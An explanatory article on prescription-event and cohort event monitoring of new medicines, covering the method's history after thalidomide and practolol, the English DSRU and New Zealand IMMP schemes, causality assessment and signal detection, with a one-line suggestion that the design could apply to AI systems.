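# Prescription-event monitoring and cohort event monitoring: following the users of new medicines, and how the method could apply to AI systems

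## Why follow every user of a new medicine instead of waiting for reports?

Prescription-event monitoring (PEM) and cohort event monitoring (CEM) are two versions of one method for studying the safety of a medicine once it is on sale. Researchers identify people as they start taking the medicine and, a week to a year or more later, ask what has happened to each of them since, including illnesses, accidents, hospital admissions and deaths, whether or not anyone blames the medicine. In PEM, which began in New Zealand and England, researchers find the patients through prescriptions. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls its version CEM because most countries with endemic malaria treat the disease without prescriptions, as David Coulter explained when he drafted WHO's *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antimalarial medicines* (2007). In principle, researchers could use the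 same design to follow people who start using a newly released AI system.

Most countries rely on spontaneous reporting, which is simpler than following every user. A doctor, company or patient who suspects that a medicine has done harm sends a report to a national centre, which encourages people to report but does little else to find cases. This system costs little and covers every medicine for as long as anyone takes it.

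### What trials leave unknown

That knowledge comes mostly from clinical trials. Trials before approval enrol few, specially selected people and treat them under ideal conditions, so they have little statistical power to find uncommon side effects (Talisuna, Staedke and D'Alessandro, 2006, *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa*). For the standard new medicines that European regulators approved between 2000 and 2010, the median number of patients studied before approval was about 1,700. Suppose such a medicine causes liver failure in one user out of 10,000. About five times in six, a trial programme of that size would have no cases. If half a million people then took the medicine, about fifty of them would suffer liver failure.

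Besides being small, trials can differ greatly from ordinary use. When African governments adopted artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs), now the standard treatment for uncomplicated malaria, nobody had established how safe antimalarial treatment was for pregnant women or for patients who also had HIV, tuberculosis or malnutrition. People also bought antimalarials from shops and took them for any fever, which no trial protocol would allow. Talisuna and colleagues cite a Ugandan study at seven sites that found traces of chloroquine, an older malaria drug, in the urine of 32 to 80% of the general population.

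Time is another limit. George Teeling Smith of the Office of Health Economics in London quoted two American epidemiologists, Shapiro and Sloane, as saying that nobody can rule out at launch uncommon effects, effects that appear only with long use, or effects that stay hidden for years or decades. Following new users for a year helps mainly to find uncommon effects that appear early.

### What voluntary reports leave out

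Spontaneous reporting only partly fills these gaps. A centre that receives forty reports of a rash does not know whether forty people had the rash or four thousand. It also lacks a denominator, which is the number of people who took the medicine or the total time they took it. WHO warns that reporting rates are generally very low and strongly biased, so nobody can calculate a risk from the reports or use them to compare two medicines fairly.

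Even a widely used medicine can generate very few reports. *Assessment of global reporting of adverse drug reactions for anti-malarials* (Kuemmerle, Dodoo and colleagues, 2011) found 21,312 reports of suspected reactions to antimalarials in WHO's worldwide database from 1968 to 2008. Only 60 of them, from nine countries, concerned artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs). National programmes distributed about 240 million ACT treatments between 2004 and 2008 alone, so there was roughly one report for every four million treatments.

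The reports also underrepresented the places with the most malaria. Sub-Saharan Africa had 86% of the world's estimated malaria cases but sent less than 2% of the reports. Mefloquine drew the most reports, and 79% of those came from rich or malaria-free countries, where people mostly take it to prevent malaria while travelling. The world's main file on antimalarial safety therefore largely described travellers. Single countries also sent most of the reports in peak years. Thailand sent 1,458 of the 2,289 reports for 1997, and the Netherlands sent 1,464 of the 2,025 for 2004. The totals alone can't show whether a peak came from more harm or more reporting.

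The figure of 60 may be somewhat low. About 2,000 further reports, nearly all from Thailand in the mid-1990s, listed an artemisinin drug alongside another antimalarial, but Kuemmerle and colleagues could not tell whether the patients had taken the two as a combination. Even if all of these reports counted, they would mostly describe one country before ACT use expanded greatly. The shortage of reports also does not show whether ACTs were safe.

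Harms that nobody reports because nobody suspects the product caused them are harder to notice than a missing denominator. The difference between an adverse event and an adverse reaction matters here. An adverse event is any unwanted occurrence after a person starts using a product, whether or not the product caused it. It is called an adverse reaction when someone knows or suspects that the product caused it.

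Suppose a 70-year-old woman starts a new tablet for high blood pressure and three weeks later falls on the stairs and breaks her leg. The broken leg is an adverse event. Her doctor will probably not report it, because people her age sometimes fall anyway. If she fell because the tablet lowered her blood pressure so sharply that she fainted on standing up, the broken leg is an adverse reaction, but a doctor who sees only one fracture has almost no way of knowing that.

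Now suppose that a research centre asks doctors to report everything that happened to 10,000 patients after they started the tablet, and counts forty fractures in the first month and about ten in each later month. The counts reveal a pattern even though no doctor suspected the tablet. Epidemiologists call this a signal, which is information that suggests, without proving, a new or changed link between a product and an event that deserves investigation.

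WHO tells centres to ask clinicians for all events, without judging their cause, because unexpected reactions are the ones most likely to be missed if doctors report only what they suspect. WHO's list of things to record includes accidents, pregnancies, changes in an existing illness, all deaths and unexpected improvements. This means the records also include many events that the medicine didn't cause. In malaria clinics, Talisuna and colleagues note, health workers often struggle to tell an adverse event from a symptom of malaria.

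### From thalidomide to the first schemes

The idea of systematically monitoring medicines came from the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The Australian obstetrician William McBride raised the alarm in a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961. Anderson (2016), in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, puts the number of affected children at around 10,000, while the review *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates 12,000, of whom 40% died. According to Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, nobody anywhere was systematically monitoring new medicines at the time. The link was discovered because a physician noticed it among his own patients.

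Governments responded by setting up spontaneous reporting systems, such as Britain's Yellow Card system. The statistician David Finney helped create the British system, but he had also been thinking about something more ambitious. While he was on sabbatical at Harvard in 1962, a colleague in preventive medicine had suggested that he consider what statisticians could do to predict and prevent another thalidomide. Finney found no data to work with, so he began to think about how to collect some.

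The idea of prescription-event monitoring goes back to Finney (1965), *The design and logic of a monitor of drug use*, which proposed listing all prescriptions and linking them to all events, or the other way round. *A study of automated information processing systems in drug reaction surveillance* summarises how Finney's scheme would work in practice. Doctors would use a long, carefully prepared list of reactions and events and report every instance among their patients, whether or not they thought a drug was responsible. A central computer would continuously compile the reports and check them for hints of unexpected drug behaviour.

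A second disaster, which happened with a reporting system already in place, showed what voluntary reports could miss. Practolol, a heart medicine, went on sale in Britain in 1970. The first reports of harm did not appear until 1974, partly because early use was limited and partly because the reactions developed slowly. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 patients with dry and scarred eyes, some of whom also had rashes, hearing damage or peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Three suffered profound loss of sight. By the time the company withdrew the tablets in September 1976, there had been over 1,000 cases, according to Teeling Smith. Dry eyes are a common complaint, and a doctor would have had little reason to connect them with a heart medicine.

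The practolol case supports asking about all events more than it supports a short follow-up, because Teeling Smith thought that even monitoring 100,000 patients for a year would probably have missed the problem.

New Zealand acted first, with its Intensified Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Scheme, which Medsafe (2019), the country's medicines regulator, dates to 1977. It became known as the Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme and built its groups of patients from prescription data (*An overview of pharmacoepidemiology in New Zealand*). In England, Bill Inman, who had worked with Finney on the Yellow Card system, started prescription-event monitoring at Southampton University in the early 1980s.

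### What the schemes have in common

Researchers have since used several names for such programmes, and "intensive monitoring" often covers them all. Procedures differ between countries, but six features define the method:

1. The centre chooses a named product, usually one that has just come on the market.
2. It has a way to find the product's new users, such as prescriptions, pharmacy records or the registers of selected clinics.
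3. It observes each person from first use. Epidemiologists call such a group an inception cohort. A patient who fell ill in the first week and stopped the medicine would be missing from a group assembled six months later, and the medicine would look safer than it was.
4. It systematically requests all events for every member of the cohort, and does not wait for anyone to become suspicious.
5. It knows the denominator, and can therefore calculate an incidence rate: new events divided by the users' total time under observation. Thirty fractures among 10,000 people whom it observed for half a year each make six per 1,000 person-years.
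6. One central team reads the answers, puts them into standard terms and assesses whether the product could be the cause. The doctor or nurse who fills in the form needs only to describe what happened.

The centre enrols the first several thousand new users it can find and seeks an answer about each of them, rather than following everyone who takes a popular medicine. WHO aims for about 10,000 patients. In *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines*, a systematic review of 69 studies published between 2006 and 2016, the median cohort was about 10,500 patients for conventional PEM, 6,900 for the New Zealand programme and 4,800 for CEM. Doctors do not always reply. In an early English experiment on two arthritis medicines, Inman's unit asked 9,000 doctors about 16,000 patients and received a little over 7,000 forms.

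People in the field usually place the method between spontaneous reporting and controlled studies. It improves on voluntary reports where they are weakest, because it yields rates and can pick up events that nobody suspected. It is weaker than a controlled study at proving cause because its basic form has no comparator, meaning another group, or another period in the same people, to compare the rate with. Without one, the centre may not know the background rate, which is how often the event would have occurred in the same people without the product.

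One of the two medicines in that English experiment, benoxaprofen, shows both the usefulness of a denominator and the limits of a cohort. Teeling Smith reports that Inman found three cases of liver damage possibly associated with it. Natural causes would have produced about two in a population of that age, and one extra case was no basis for a general warning. Voluntary reports alone could not have supported that calculation. But they did lead the government to suspend the medicine's licence in August 1982, on the advice of the Committee on Safety of Medicines. The committee had by then received 3,500 reports, including 61 deaths, about half from liver failure.

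Spontaneous reporting deserves more credit than advocates of active follow-up sometimes give it. Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, judges that spontaneous reporting, together with the medical literature, has been the most effective and efficient way of recognising new adverse reactions since the 1960s. Talisuna and colleagues considered prospective follow-up of treated patients "probably the most ideal, yet least pragmatic" of the epidemiological methods open to African countries, because it is expensive and labour-intensive.

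Voluntary reports will probably be the first sign of a rare and dramatic harm that doctors readily connect with the medicine, because a report can come from the doctor of anyone who takes it. By mid-1982 about 500,000 people in Britain had taken benoxaprofen, whereas Inman's forms covered a few thousand. But voluntary reports may never reveal a modest rise in falls or dry eyes among new users.

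## How does prescription-event monitoring work in England?

In England, researchers found the users of a new medicine through the office that processes National Health Service (NHS) prescriptions. They asked each user's general practitioner (GP) what had happened to the patient since. The Drug Safety Research Unit (DSRU) in Southampton, an independent charity that works with the University of Portsmouth, developed this system from Inman's first studies.

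### From the pharmacy to the green form

Suppose that the imaginary 70-year-old woman who broke her leg after starting a new blood-pressure tablet got her prescription from her GP in Leeds in 2010, soon after the tablet came on the market. A pharmacist dispensed the tablets and sent the prescription to NHS Prescription Services, which processed prescriptions from all over England so that the NHS could pay the pharmacies. Under a long-standing arrangement, this office sent the DSRU secure data on prescriptions for the medicines the unit was studying, starting as soon as each medicine went on sale.

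The unit now knew who the woman was, which doctor had prescribed the tablet and when. It waited six months to a year, depending on the study, and then posted a questionnaire, called the "green form" after its colour, to her GP rather than contacting her. The unit took patients in order of prescription date until it had enough, usually 10,000, so the cohort for a popular medicine consisted of its earliest users.

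The green form was short, because the unit did not pay doctors to complete it and wanted as many replies as possible. Even so, only about half the forms came back, so the unit had to send out about 20,000 to get a cohort of 10,000. The GP filled in the woman's age and sex and some details of the treatment, such as when she had started and stopped it. The main task was to go through her notes and list every significant event since she began taking the tablet.

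The DSRU defines an event broadly, to include new diagnoses, hospital admissions, referrals to a consultant and any unexpected improvement or worsening of an existing illness. Doctors should also list suspected drug reactions, clinically important changes in laboratory results and any other complaint that seemed worth recording in the notes. The woman's fracture would count both as a new diagnosis and as a reason for going to hospital, and her GP did not have to decide whether the tablet had made her fall.

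A GP can copy an event onto the form only if it is in the patient's notes, so PEM misses the many events that patients don't take to a doctor. If the woman had felt faint on the stairs and told nobody, the unit would not have learned about it. Someone with dry eyes, which practolol caused, might buy drops from a pharmacy for months before mentioning the problem to a doctor.

### From the form to a rate

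When the form came back, staff at the unit translated the doctor's words into standard terms, so that one GP's "faint" and another's "syncope" would be recorded as the same event. *Terminology in prescription-event monitoring* (Kubota and Inman, 1994) describes the dictionary that the unit built for this while processing 500,000 events from 460,000 patients. The dictionary had 24 broad classes containing 108 high-level terms and 1,197 low-level terms. Staff gave each event a low-level term, usually without any opinion from the GP about the cause. To estimate how often something happened, they combined some of the low-level terms under a high-level one.

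The dictionary level at which events are grouped can affect whether anyone notices a problem. Forty fractures in a month would probably attract attention, but might not if they were counted as ten kinds of fracture with four cases each. A group that is too broad, however, can hide a handful of unusual events among hundreds of ordinary ones. When the unit later tested automatic searches for signals on its completed studies, it concluded that it needed to search at several levels of the dictionary.

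The unit could use the start and stop dates from the forms to calculate incidence rates and see whether an event was more common in the first month of treatment than later.

When a green form gave too little detail about an event, the unit wrote to the GP again with questions about it. If fractures had stood out, for example, it could have asked whether the patients had fainted, what their blood pressure had been and which other medicines they were taking. The unit could do this while the study was still running, so it could also investigate concerns first raised elsewhere.

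The unit also followed up deaths, because the GP may not have known the cause when filling in the form. It followed up pregnancies to find out about the baby, since a woman who became pregnant while taking a medicine may still have been pregnant when the form arrived. Few women become pregnant during any one study, so the DSRU combined the outcomes of pregnancies exposed to new drugs across studies, as *Post-marketing studies* (1998) reports.

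### What the system needs from the NHS

PEM depends on the way the NHS pays for medicines. Because a single office processes the prescriptions that English pharmacies dispense, the DSRU could find new users across the country and send a form to any GP who prescribed the medicine, without first recruiting doctors or pharmacies. Databases of electronic medical records usually cover only some practices, so researchers using them may need longer to find 10,000 users of a new product. Researchers would struggle to compile a national list of users in a country where dozens of insurers pay for medicines or where patients buy them over the counter.

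The data also come from prescriptions that pharmacies have dispensed. Dispensing is better evidence of use than a doctor's prescription alone, because some patients never collect their medicine, but it doesn't prove that the patient took it.

The method also requires a doctor who knows what has happened to the patient. People in the NHS register with a GP, whose record of them generally lasts for life, follows them when they move and includes their hospital care. In the example, the surgeon who treated the broken leg would have written to the woman's GP, so the unit could learn about the fracture, the hospital stay and anything a specialist found there from one form sent to the GP. Without such a record, the unit would have had to contact every hospital that might have treated her, or ask the woman herself.

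The unit did all this without asking patients for permission. Doctors and health services have a duty of confidentiality, so they normally need a patient's consent before they give researchers information that identifies the patient. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows that duty to be set aside for medical research. Under this section, the Ethics and Confidentiality Committee of the National Information Governance Board supported the DSRU's access to identifiable information without consent, in a decision that the unit dates to October 2009.

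There are practical reasons for this exception. The unit learned who the patients were from the prescription data, so it could not have asked for their consent before it had that data. A consent requirement would also have excluded patients who had died, and those who were very ill might not have answered. A safety study most needs to include these two groups. But most people in these studies probably did not know that a research unit held details of their illnesses, and they had to rely on the committee and the unit's confidentiality rules to protect them.

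### How many medicines and patients

According to *Post-marketing studies*, by November 1998 the DSRU had completed 65 PEM studies, with a mean of 10,979 patients each, and held clinical information on more than 700,000 people. It had completed 78 studies by 2002 and 109 by 2011. The median cohort in 2011 was 11,680 patients, and half of the studies had between 8,670 and 13,632. The medicines studied included treatments for asthma, diabetes, epilepsy, depression, schizophrenia and urinary incontinence.

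The most recent total, from the DSRU (2023), is "over 120 drug safety studies" in general practice and hospitals. This total covers every type of study the unit does, so the number of PEM studies must be lower. The pace also seems to have slowed a great deal. The unit completed 31 PEM studies between 2002 and 2011, but the 2023 total is only a little above the 109 it had reached by 2011.

### Modified PEM

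The green form's simplicity became a drawback when researchers wanted to answer a specific question. Suppose patients on a new arthritis drug have a surprising number of stomach bleeds. The drug may be causing them, but GPs may also have given it mainly to patients who had already bled on older drugs and were likely to bleed again whatever they took. Epidemiologists call this channelling, the tendency for new drugs to go first to patients who differ from the users of older ones. The green form collected too little about patients' earlier health to show how much channelling had occurred.

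Regulators also required a company that applied to sell a new medicine in the European Union to submit a risk management plan, which set out the medicine's known and possible risks and how the company would study them after launch. European guidelines included PEM among the methods that companies could use, but a general list of events might not answer a regulator's question about a specific risk, such as one kind of heart problem.

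The DSRU responded with Modified PEM. The unit found patients from prescriptions and wrote to their GPs as before, but it designed a longer questionnaire for each study. Doctors still listed all events, so the unit could still detect unexpected ones. They also described the patient's health at the start of treatment, including other illnesses, other medicines and risk factors for the outcomes of interest. For certain events, they gave enough detail for the unit to check each case against a definition it had written in advance. In some studies the unit first sent a short form to find out which patients were eligible. It paid GPs a modest amount for the extra work, and the median response rate rose to 64%.

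The unit has used the modified version for several kinds of question. It studied the introduction of a new version of an asthma inhaler that contained a familiar drug. It looked at how GPs used carvedilol, a heart medicine, for patients with heart failure. In a study of rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, it compared depressive episodes before and after patients started treatment. This comparison requires more medical history than the green form provided.

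The unit running a Modified PEM study calculates how many patients it needs to answer the main question, rather than automatically aiming for 10,000. This can make a study affordable, or possible at all, if few people are likely to take the product. But a smaller cohort is less likely to include a rare harm that nobody thought to ask about, so companies and regulators who order a small study of one known risk give up some of the original method's ability to detect unexpected harms.

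### Patients who start treatment in hospital

Hospital prescribing was a larger gap. England had no national system that listed hospital prescriptions by patient, so a person who started a medicine in hospital could enter a PEM study only after a GP took over the prescribing. The study would miss anyone who reacted badly and stopped before then, which is the problem an inception cohort is meant to avoid.

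The DSRU developed Specialist Cohort Event Monitoring (SCEM) to follow such patients from their first dose. *Specialist Cohort Event Monitoring* (2024), an entry in the catalogue of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), dates the method to June 2010 and describes its steps. The NHS's clinical research networks help the unit recruit specialists who prescribe the medicine. After a specialist decides to prescribe it as part of normal care, the specialist or a colleague asks for the patient's consent to join the study. The care team uses the medical records to complete one questionnaire about the patient's health at the start and another after follow-up, which often lasts three, six or twelve months. If a GP has taken over the treatment by then, the unit can ask the GP for the missing information.

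In a hospital study, a specialist has to enrol each patient, whereas PEM identified patients from prescription data. Each hospital organisation, or NHS trust, also has to approve the research. But the unit gets information from the first day of treatment, and permission to contact patients' GPs and perhaps to follow the patients for longer. It can also enrol patients on another treatment at the same time for comparison. In a study of a slow-release form of the antipsychotic quetiapine, for example, the unit also followed patients who took the ordinary form.

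Another antipsychotic, asenapine, shows why regulators wanted this kind of study. The European Commission approved it in September 2010 for moderate to severe manic episodes in adults with bipolar I disorder. Layton and Shakir (2015), in *An Observational Post-Authorization Safety Specialist Cohort Event Monitoring Study (SCEM)*, report that the trials that provided its safety data included 3,457 patients, but only 631 had bipolar I disorder, and only 16 of those 631 had taken the drug for more than a year.

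In the OBSERVA study, the DSRU aimed to follow about 1,000 patients for 12 weeks after psychiatrists in England, Wales and Scotland started them on asenapine. Layton and Shakir particularly wanted to learn about people who stopped the drug before a GP took over their care. The main questions were about known effects that were not yet well described, including heavy sleepiness, weight gain, numbness in the mouth and swelling of the tongue or throat. The unit also planned to ask whether patients followed the instruction not to eat or drink for ten minutes after taking asenapine, which dissolves under the tongue. Merck, the manufacturer, paid for the study. The final report came in January 2018, fourteen months later than planned, according to EMA's *An Observational Post-Authorisation Safety Specialist Cohort Monitoring Study (SCEM)* (2012).

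The DSRU planned a Modified PEM study of asenapine in general practice alongside OBSERVA, with a target of about 5,000 patients, according to the EMA register (2013). Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial-registry records, gives the study's enrolment as 122, but it is a weak source for this number. If the figure is right, the study reached about 2% of its target, perhaps because few GPs prescribed the drug. PEM finds patients through prescriptions, so it cannot build a large cohort for a medicine that very few people take.

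### Bleeding on rivaroxaban: the ROSE study

The unit's study of rivaroxaban, the Rivaroxaban Observational Safety Evaluation (ROSE), was much larger. Rivaroxaban is a newer alternative to warfarin for preventing blood clots, and both drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. The DSRU invited every NHS trust in England and Wales to take part, and 83 enrolled patients. *Incidence of major and clinically relevant non-major bleeding in patients prescribed rivaroxaban* (Evans, Davies and colleagues, 2020) reports that 4,846 people consented between September 2013 and January 2016. The unit received both questionnaires for 95% of them, which gave it 2,542 patients on rivaroxaban and 2,067 on warfarin to analyse, along with 12 on other drugs.

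Each patient was in the study for 12 weeks. Hospital staff copied the relevant details from the medical records, and a doctor at the unit classified every bleed. A second doctor reviewed the ambiguous ones, and an outside expert confirmed every bleed the unit had classed as major. This is far more checking than an event reported on a green form usually receives.

The 2020 paper covers 965 patients who took rivaroxaban because they had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Their median age was 76. The main question was how often they had major bleeding in the stomach or gut, the urinary and genital tract, or the skull. Major bleeds occurred in two patients (0.2%) at each of these sites. In total, ten patients (1.0%) had a major bleed anywhere in the body, and 41 had a less serious bleed that was still clinically relevant.

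Comparing ROSE with earlier research requires accounting for how long each study followed its patients. In ROCKET AF, the main clinical trial, 3.2% of patients on rivaroxaban had a major bleed in the stomach or gut, compared with 0.2% in ROSE, but the trial followed patients for a median of 707 days and ROSE for 12 weeks. When Evans and colleagues adjusted for time, ROSE had the higher rate of major bleeding overall, at 5.5 per 100 patient-years against 3.6 in the trial. ROSE's rate is based on ten bleeds, which are too few to show a real difference, and its 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 10.1 includes the trial's figure. Evans and colleagues also warn that the studies differed in design, and that ROSE's reviews of medical records may have affected the number of bleeds it found.

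The unit included 2,067 patients on warfarin to learn why doctors chose one drug or the other, and how the patients' risks of bleeding and stroke differed at the start. It did not design the study to compare their outcomes with those of the rivaroxaban patients. The two groups had different entry rules about earlier treatment with anticoagulants, and 137 of the 965 rivaroxaban patients had switched directly from warfarin. These differences would have made a comparison unfair even though both groups came from the same hospitals over the same months, so Evans and colleagues left the warfarin group's bleeding results out of the paper.

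The choice of hospitals may also have affected the results. Evans and colleagues compared the trusts that took part with those that did not, and found no obvious differences in region or type. But the participating trusts had higher rivaroxaban sales and were slightly more likely to have guidelines for using it. Their doctors may have had more practice in choosing suitable patients, in which case bleeding could be more common elsewhere.

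## How did New Zealand's monitoring programme work?

New Zealand's Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme (IMMP) asked pharmacists for the names of people taking a new medicine, and asked doctors what had happened to those people since. It ran in Dunedin from 1977 to 2013 as a branch of the national centre that collects voluntary reports of side effects, according to *An overview of pharmacoepidemiology in New Zealand*. A physician read each event as a clinical case and judged whether the medicine could have caused it, whereas the English unit relied mainly on counting events.

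David Coulter, who was responsible for the programme, later described its methods in the malaria handbook he drafted for WHO. The handbook reproduces the programme's coding sheet, part of its dictionary and several of its printouts, so readers can see how the staff handled real patients.

### How patients and events entered the records

The programme followed a short list of medicines. *The Role of the New Zealand Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme* (Clark and Harrison-Woolrych, 2006) describes its purpose as finding previously unrecognised reactions to selected new medicines. The list included omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, sumatriptan, which treats migraine, and the arthritis painkillers celecoxib and rofecoxib. In the WHO handbook, Coulter advises centres to choose new medicines that many people will use and that matter for public health.

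If the imaginary woman with the new blood-pressure tablet had lived in Dunedin, and the tablet had been on the list, her pharmacist would have written her prescription details on a form by hand and posted it to the programme in a prepaid envelope. Pharmacists throughout the country did this, but they filled in some entries late, which made the data harder to compile. In *Electronic capture of dispensing data*, Harrison-Woolrych, Jamieson and colleagues (2011) asked 100 randomly selected community pharmacists and all 28 hospital pharmacies in New Zealand what they thought of sending the records electronically instead.

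New Zealand's list of users depended on the goodwill of each pharmacy, whereas England's required no extra effort from pharmacists. If a New Zealand pharmacy stopped sending forms, its customers would be missing from the cohort.

The programme then sent a follow-up questionnaire to the doctor who had prescribed the medicine. Doctors and pharmacists both replied at high rates. New Zealand's small population of about four million probably helped, because the staff could build a good working relationship with prescribers.

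The programme also collected events from sources other than questionnaires. It belonged to the national reporting centre, so it could add voluntary reports about a monitored medicine to the same cohort. Pharmacists' returns sometimes contained information about events too. Staff also searched other health databases for people in the cohort, a method called record linkage. New Zealand gives patients a National Health Index number, and the Ministry of Health added this number to the national death records in 1988. If the woman's doctor forgot to mention her broken leg, staff could still find it in hospital admission records. They could also use linkage to find deaths and illnesses that occurred after the last questionnaire.

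Combining sources in this way finds more events but makes the rates harder to interpret. If newspapers blamed a medicine for rashes, doctors might report more rashes but no more of other events. The programme would still know how many people had taken the medicine, but part of the rise in reported rashes would come from the publicity.

### Why the programme needed its own dictionary

When a report arrived, a physician first had to decide what had happened. The reporting doctor might have written "stomach upset", which Coulter considered too vague to record because it could mean indigestion, nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea. Once the event was clear, the physician chose a standard term for it from the programme's events dictionary.

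The programme built this dictionary itself because the standard ones had grown out of voluntary reporting and listed suspected reactions, whereas the programme recorded all events. WHO's *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antiretroviral medicines* (2013), which Coulter also drafted, notes that many event terms are missing from both main international dictionaries, WHO-ART and MedDRA. Staff using a dictionary of reactions would have had to leave out some events or record them under the nearest available term, and these would most likely have been the unexpected events that the programme existed to find.

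The dictionary had 24 main categories. Most were parts of the body or types of illness, but others covered accidents, surgery, and exposure to a medicine during pregnancy or breastfeeding. Each term had a numerical code, and staff chose the codes so that related events would appear together when a computer sorted them. Under "Eyes", for example, blindness, blurred vision and tunnel vision all had codes beginning with 20, while styes and other eyelid problems had codes beginning with 80. A reviewer could then read all the eye events for one medicine in a sensible clinical order.

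One page of the programme's printout for omeprazole lists 54 heart and circulation events. For each event, it gives the patient's age and sex, the dose, how long after starting the medicine the event began, and how likely it was that the medicine was responsible. The reviewers judged omeprazole an unlikely cause of 48 events, mostly heart failure, angina and heart attacks, often in people over 70. They judged five to be possible reactions and one to be probable, in a woman whose body tissues swelled with fluid a day after she started the medicine.

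### How a physician judged one event

A causality assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that a medicine caused one person's event. Coulter divided it into two questions. The first is whether the medicine and the event have a convincing relationship, judged from facts such as dates. The second is whether the medicine actually caused the event, judged also from pharmacology and from what has happened to other patients. The categories are answers to the first question, and Coulter regarded every answer as provisional.

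Take an 81-year-old man in the programme's records who was taking celecoxib. Three weeks after he started the drug, he developed a visual field defect, meaning that he could no longer see part of the area in front of him. The reviewer classified the relationship as "certain". The WHO handbook lists five requirements for this category:

1. The event is a specific medical finding.
2. It began at a plausible time after the patient took the medicine, and the dates are known.
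3. No other illness or medicine can explain it. The report must list the patient's other medicines or state that there were none.
4. The patient recovered within a plausible time after stopping the medicine. Specialists call this a positive dechallenge.
5. The event returned when the patient took the same medicine again on its own, which is a positive rechallenge.

If the man had recovered after stopping celecoxib but had never taken it again, the reviewer would have classified the relationship as "probable". The reviewer gave this classification to a 61-year-old man whose visual field defect began 26 days after he started rofecoxib.

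The relationship would have been only "possible" if the man on celecoxib had also had glaucoma, an eye disease that can damage the field of vision, or if nobody knew whether his sight had recovered after he stopped the drug. In either case, the timing would still have fit, but the reviewer could not have ruled out another explanation.

The relationship would have been "unlikely" if the defect had begun before his first tablet or had cleared up while he was still taking the drug. Two further categories covered reports with too little information, one for cases in which the programme expected to learn more and one for cases in which it did not.

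Restarting a medicine is the most informative step because it is a small experiment on one person, but it is not always safe. Few doctors would want to give a patient a drug again after it seemed to have damaged their sight. "Certain" cases are therefore rare, and usually arise because a patient restarted the medicine by accident or before anyone suspected it.

The categories work well for a harm that comes and goes with the medicine, but badly for some of the worst harms. A death can never be "probable", because nobody can see whether the patient would have recovered after stopping the medicine. Many patients recover from a heart attack whether or not they stop the medicine, and a stroke may leave permanent damage either way, so Coulter suggests classifying both as "possible". The woman's broken leg is also "possible", because a bone heals even if the patient keeps taking the tablet. Coulter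 does allow a reviewer to classify a severe allergic reaction immediately after an injection as "certain" without any test of stopping or restarting the medicine.

A physician who read reports one at a time could recognise a drug that blurred vision much more easily than one that caused a few extra heart attacks. To find the second kind of harm, the programme had to look at how often the event occurred.

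### From single events to a signal

Coulter's method for finding signals began with the physician's reading and used statistics mainly to test what the physician had noticed. A reviewer who saw a suspicious event checked standard reference books to see whether it was a known reaction. If it was not, the reviewer searched the programme's records for similar cases.

Coulter also recommended reading through all the events for each medicine regularly, such as every month, in the order of the dictionary. This could reveal a pattern scattered across several terms. For example, the programme's listing of eye events for celecoxib, rofecoxib and two related painkillers has 19 reports of reduced or disturbed vision printed close together. Seven are listed as blurred vision, five as reduced vision, four as abnormal vision, two as a visual field defect and one as temporary blindness.

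The reviewers had classified one of these reports as "certain", 12 as "probable" and one as "unlikely". The table lists the other five as "possible", although the handbook's commentary counts only four. Coulter called these reports a strong signal. By his rules, one very well documented "certain" case could be enough for a signal. Without such a case, the programme needed at least three "probable" cases. "Possible" cases could only add support, except that a group of unexpected deaths deserved attention even though a death could be classified no higher than "possible".

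Reviewers might dismiss an unknown reaction because it was unknown. If nobody had heard of a painkiller affecting vision, a physician might classify the first few cases as "unlikely". Coulter therefore told centres to look regularly for patterns among the "unlikely" events as well.

The staff then compared the patients who had the event with the rest of the cohort. If 20 people on a new medicine had blurred vision, for example, the staff could check whether it usually began at about the same time after starting treatment, such as in the second week. They could also check whether the affected patients took higher doses or differed from the others in age or sex. Chance alone would not usually produce such patterns, although biased reporting could. The staff could also look for similar cases in WHO's worldwide database, ask the manufacturer, and consider whether the drug's known effects on the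 body could explain the event.

The programme also had a way to check for biased reporting. Coulter (2000), in *The New Zealand Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme in pro-active safety surveillance*, describes using "incidents", which are events that reviewers do not regard as reactions to the medicine. If doctors report more of everything for one medicine than for another, it should have more incidents as well as more suspected reactions. If it has more suspected reactions but not more incidents, a general tendency to report more is a less likely explanation. This check would not detect bias from a news story that made doctors report one particular event more often.

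Computers can also search for signals without a physician reading the cases first. One common method compares the share of a medicine's reports that concern a particular event with the share for other medicines. Coulter accepted that such methods could strengthen a signal or find one that reviewers had missed. But he believed careful reading would find most signals sooner, and that a physician should examine anything the computer found.

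His view made sense in a small country, because the statistical methods are more reliable in large databases, while a physician may learn a lot from three well-described patients. *Cohort Event Monitoring*, an undated set of training slides, cites eye pain in patients taking nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, as a signal that took fewer than 1,000 patients to detect. But the approach requires an experienced physician to read thousands of mostly irrelevant events, and two physicians may classify the same case differently. By Coulter's count, the programme recorded 153 signals from 11 drugs over ten years, though some may not have been real harms.

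### A small country and a long follow-up

The New Zealand and English cohorts were once almost the same size. Coulter gives a mean of 10,964 patients for New Zealand in 2000. But England had more than ten times as many people, so a medicine gained new users much faster there. The New Zealand programme studied each drug for an average of 58 months.

This was a serious drawback for an early warning system. If a medicine harmed one user in 2,000, the programme might have taken years to record enough cases to detect the harm, while many people in larger countries were already taking the drug.

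One advantage of the long studies was that the programme collected repeated prescriptions for the same patients, so it could track how long they stayed on a medicine, why they stopped and how doctors' prescribing changed. It could also record later events. For example, the omeprazole printout includes an 89-year-old woman who died of a heart attack four years after she started the drug. An English green form would have arrived too early to include her death. The reviewer thought omeprazole was an unlikely cause, but a harm that takes years to develop would appear in the records in the same way.

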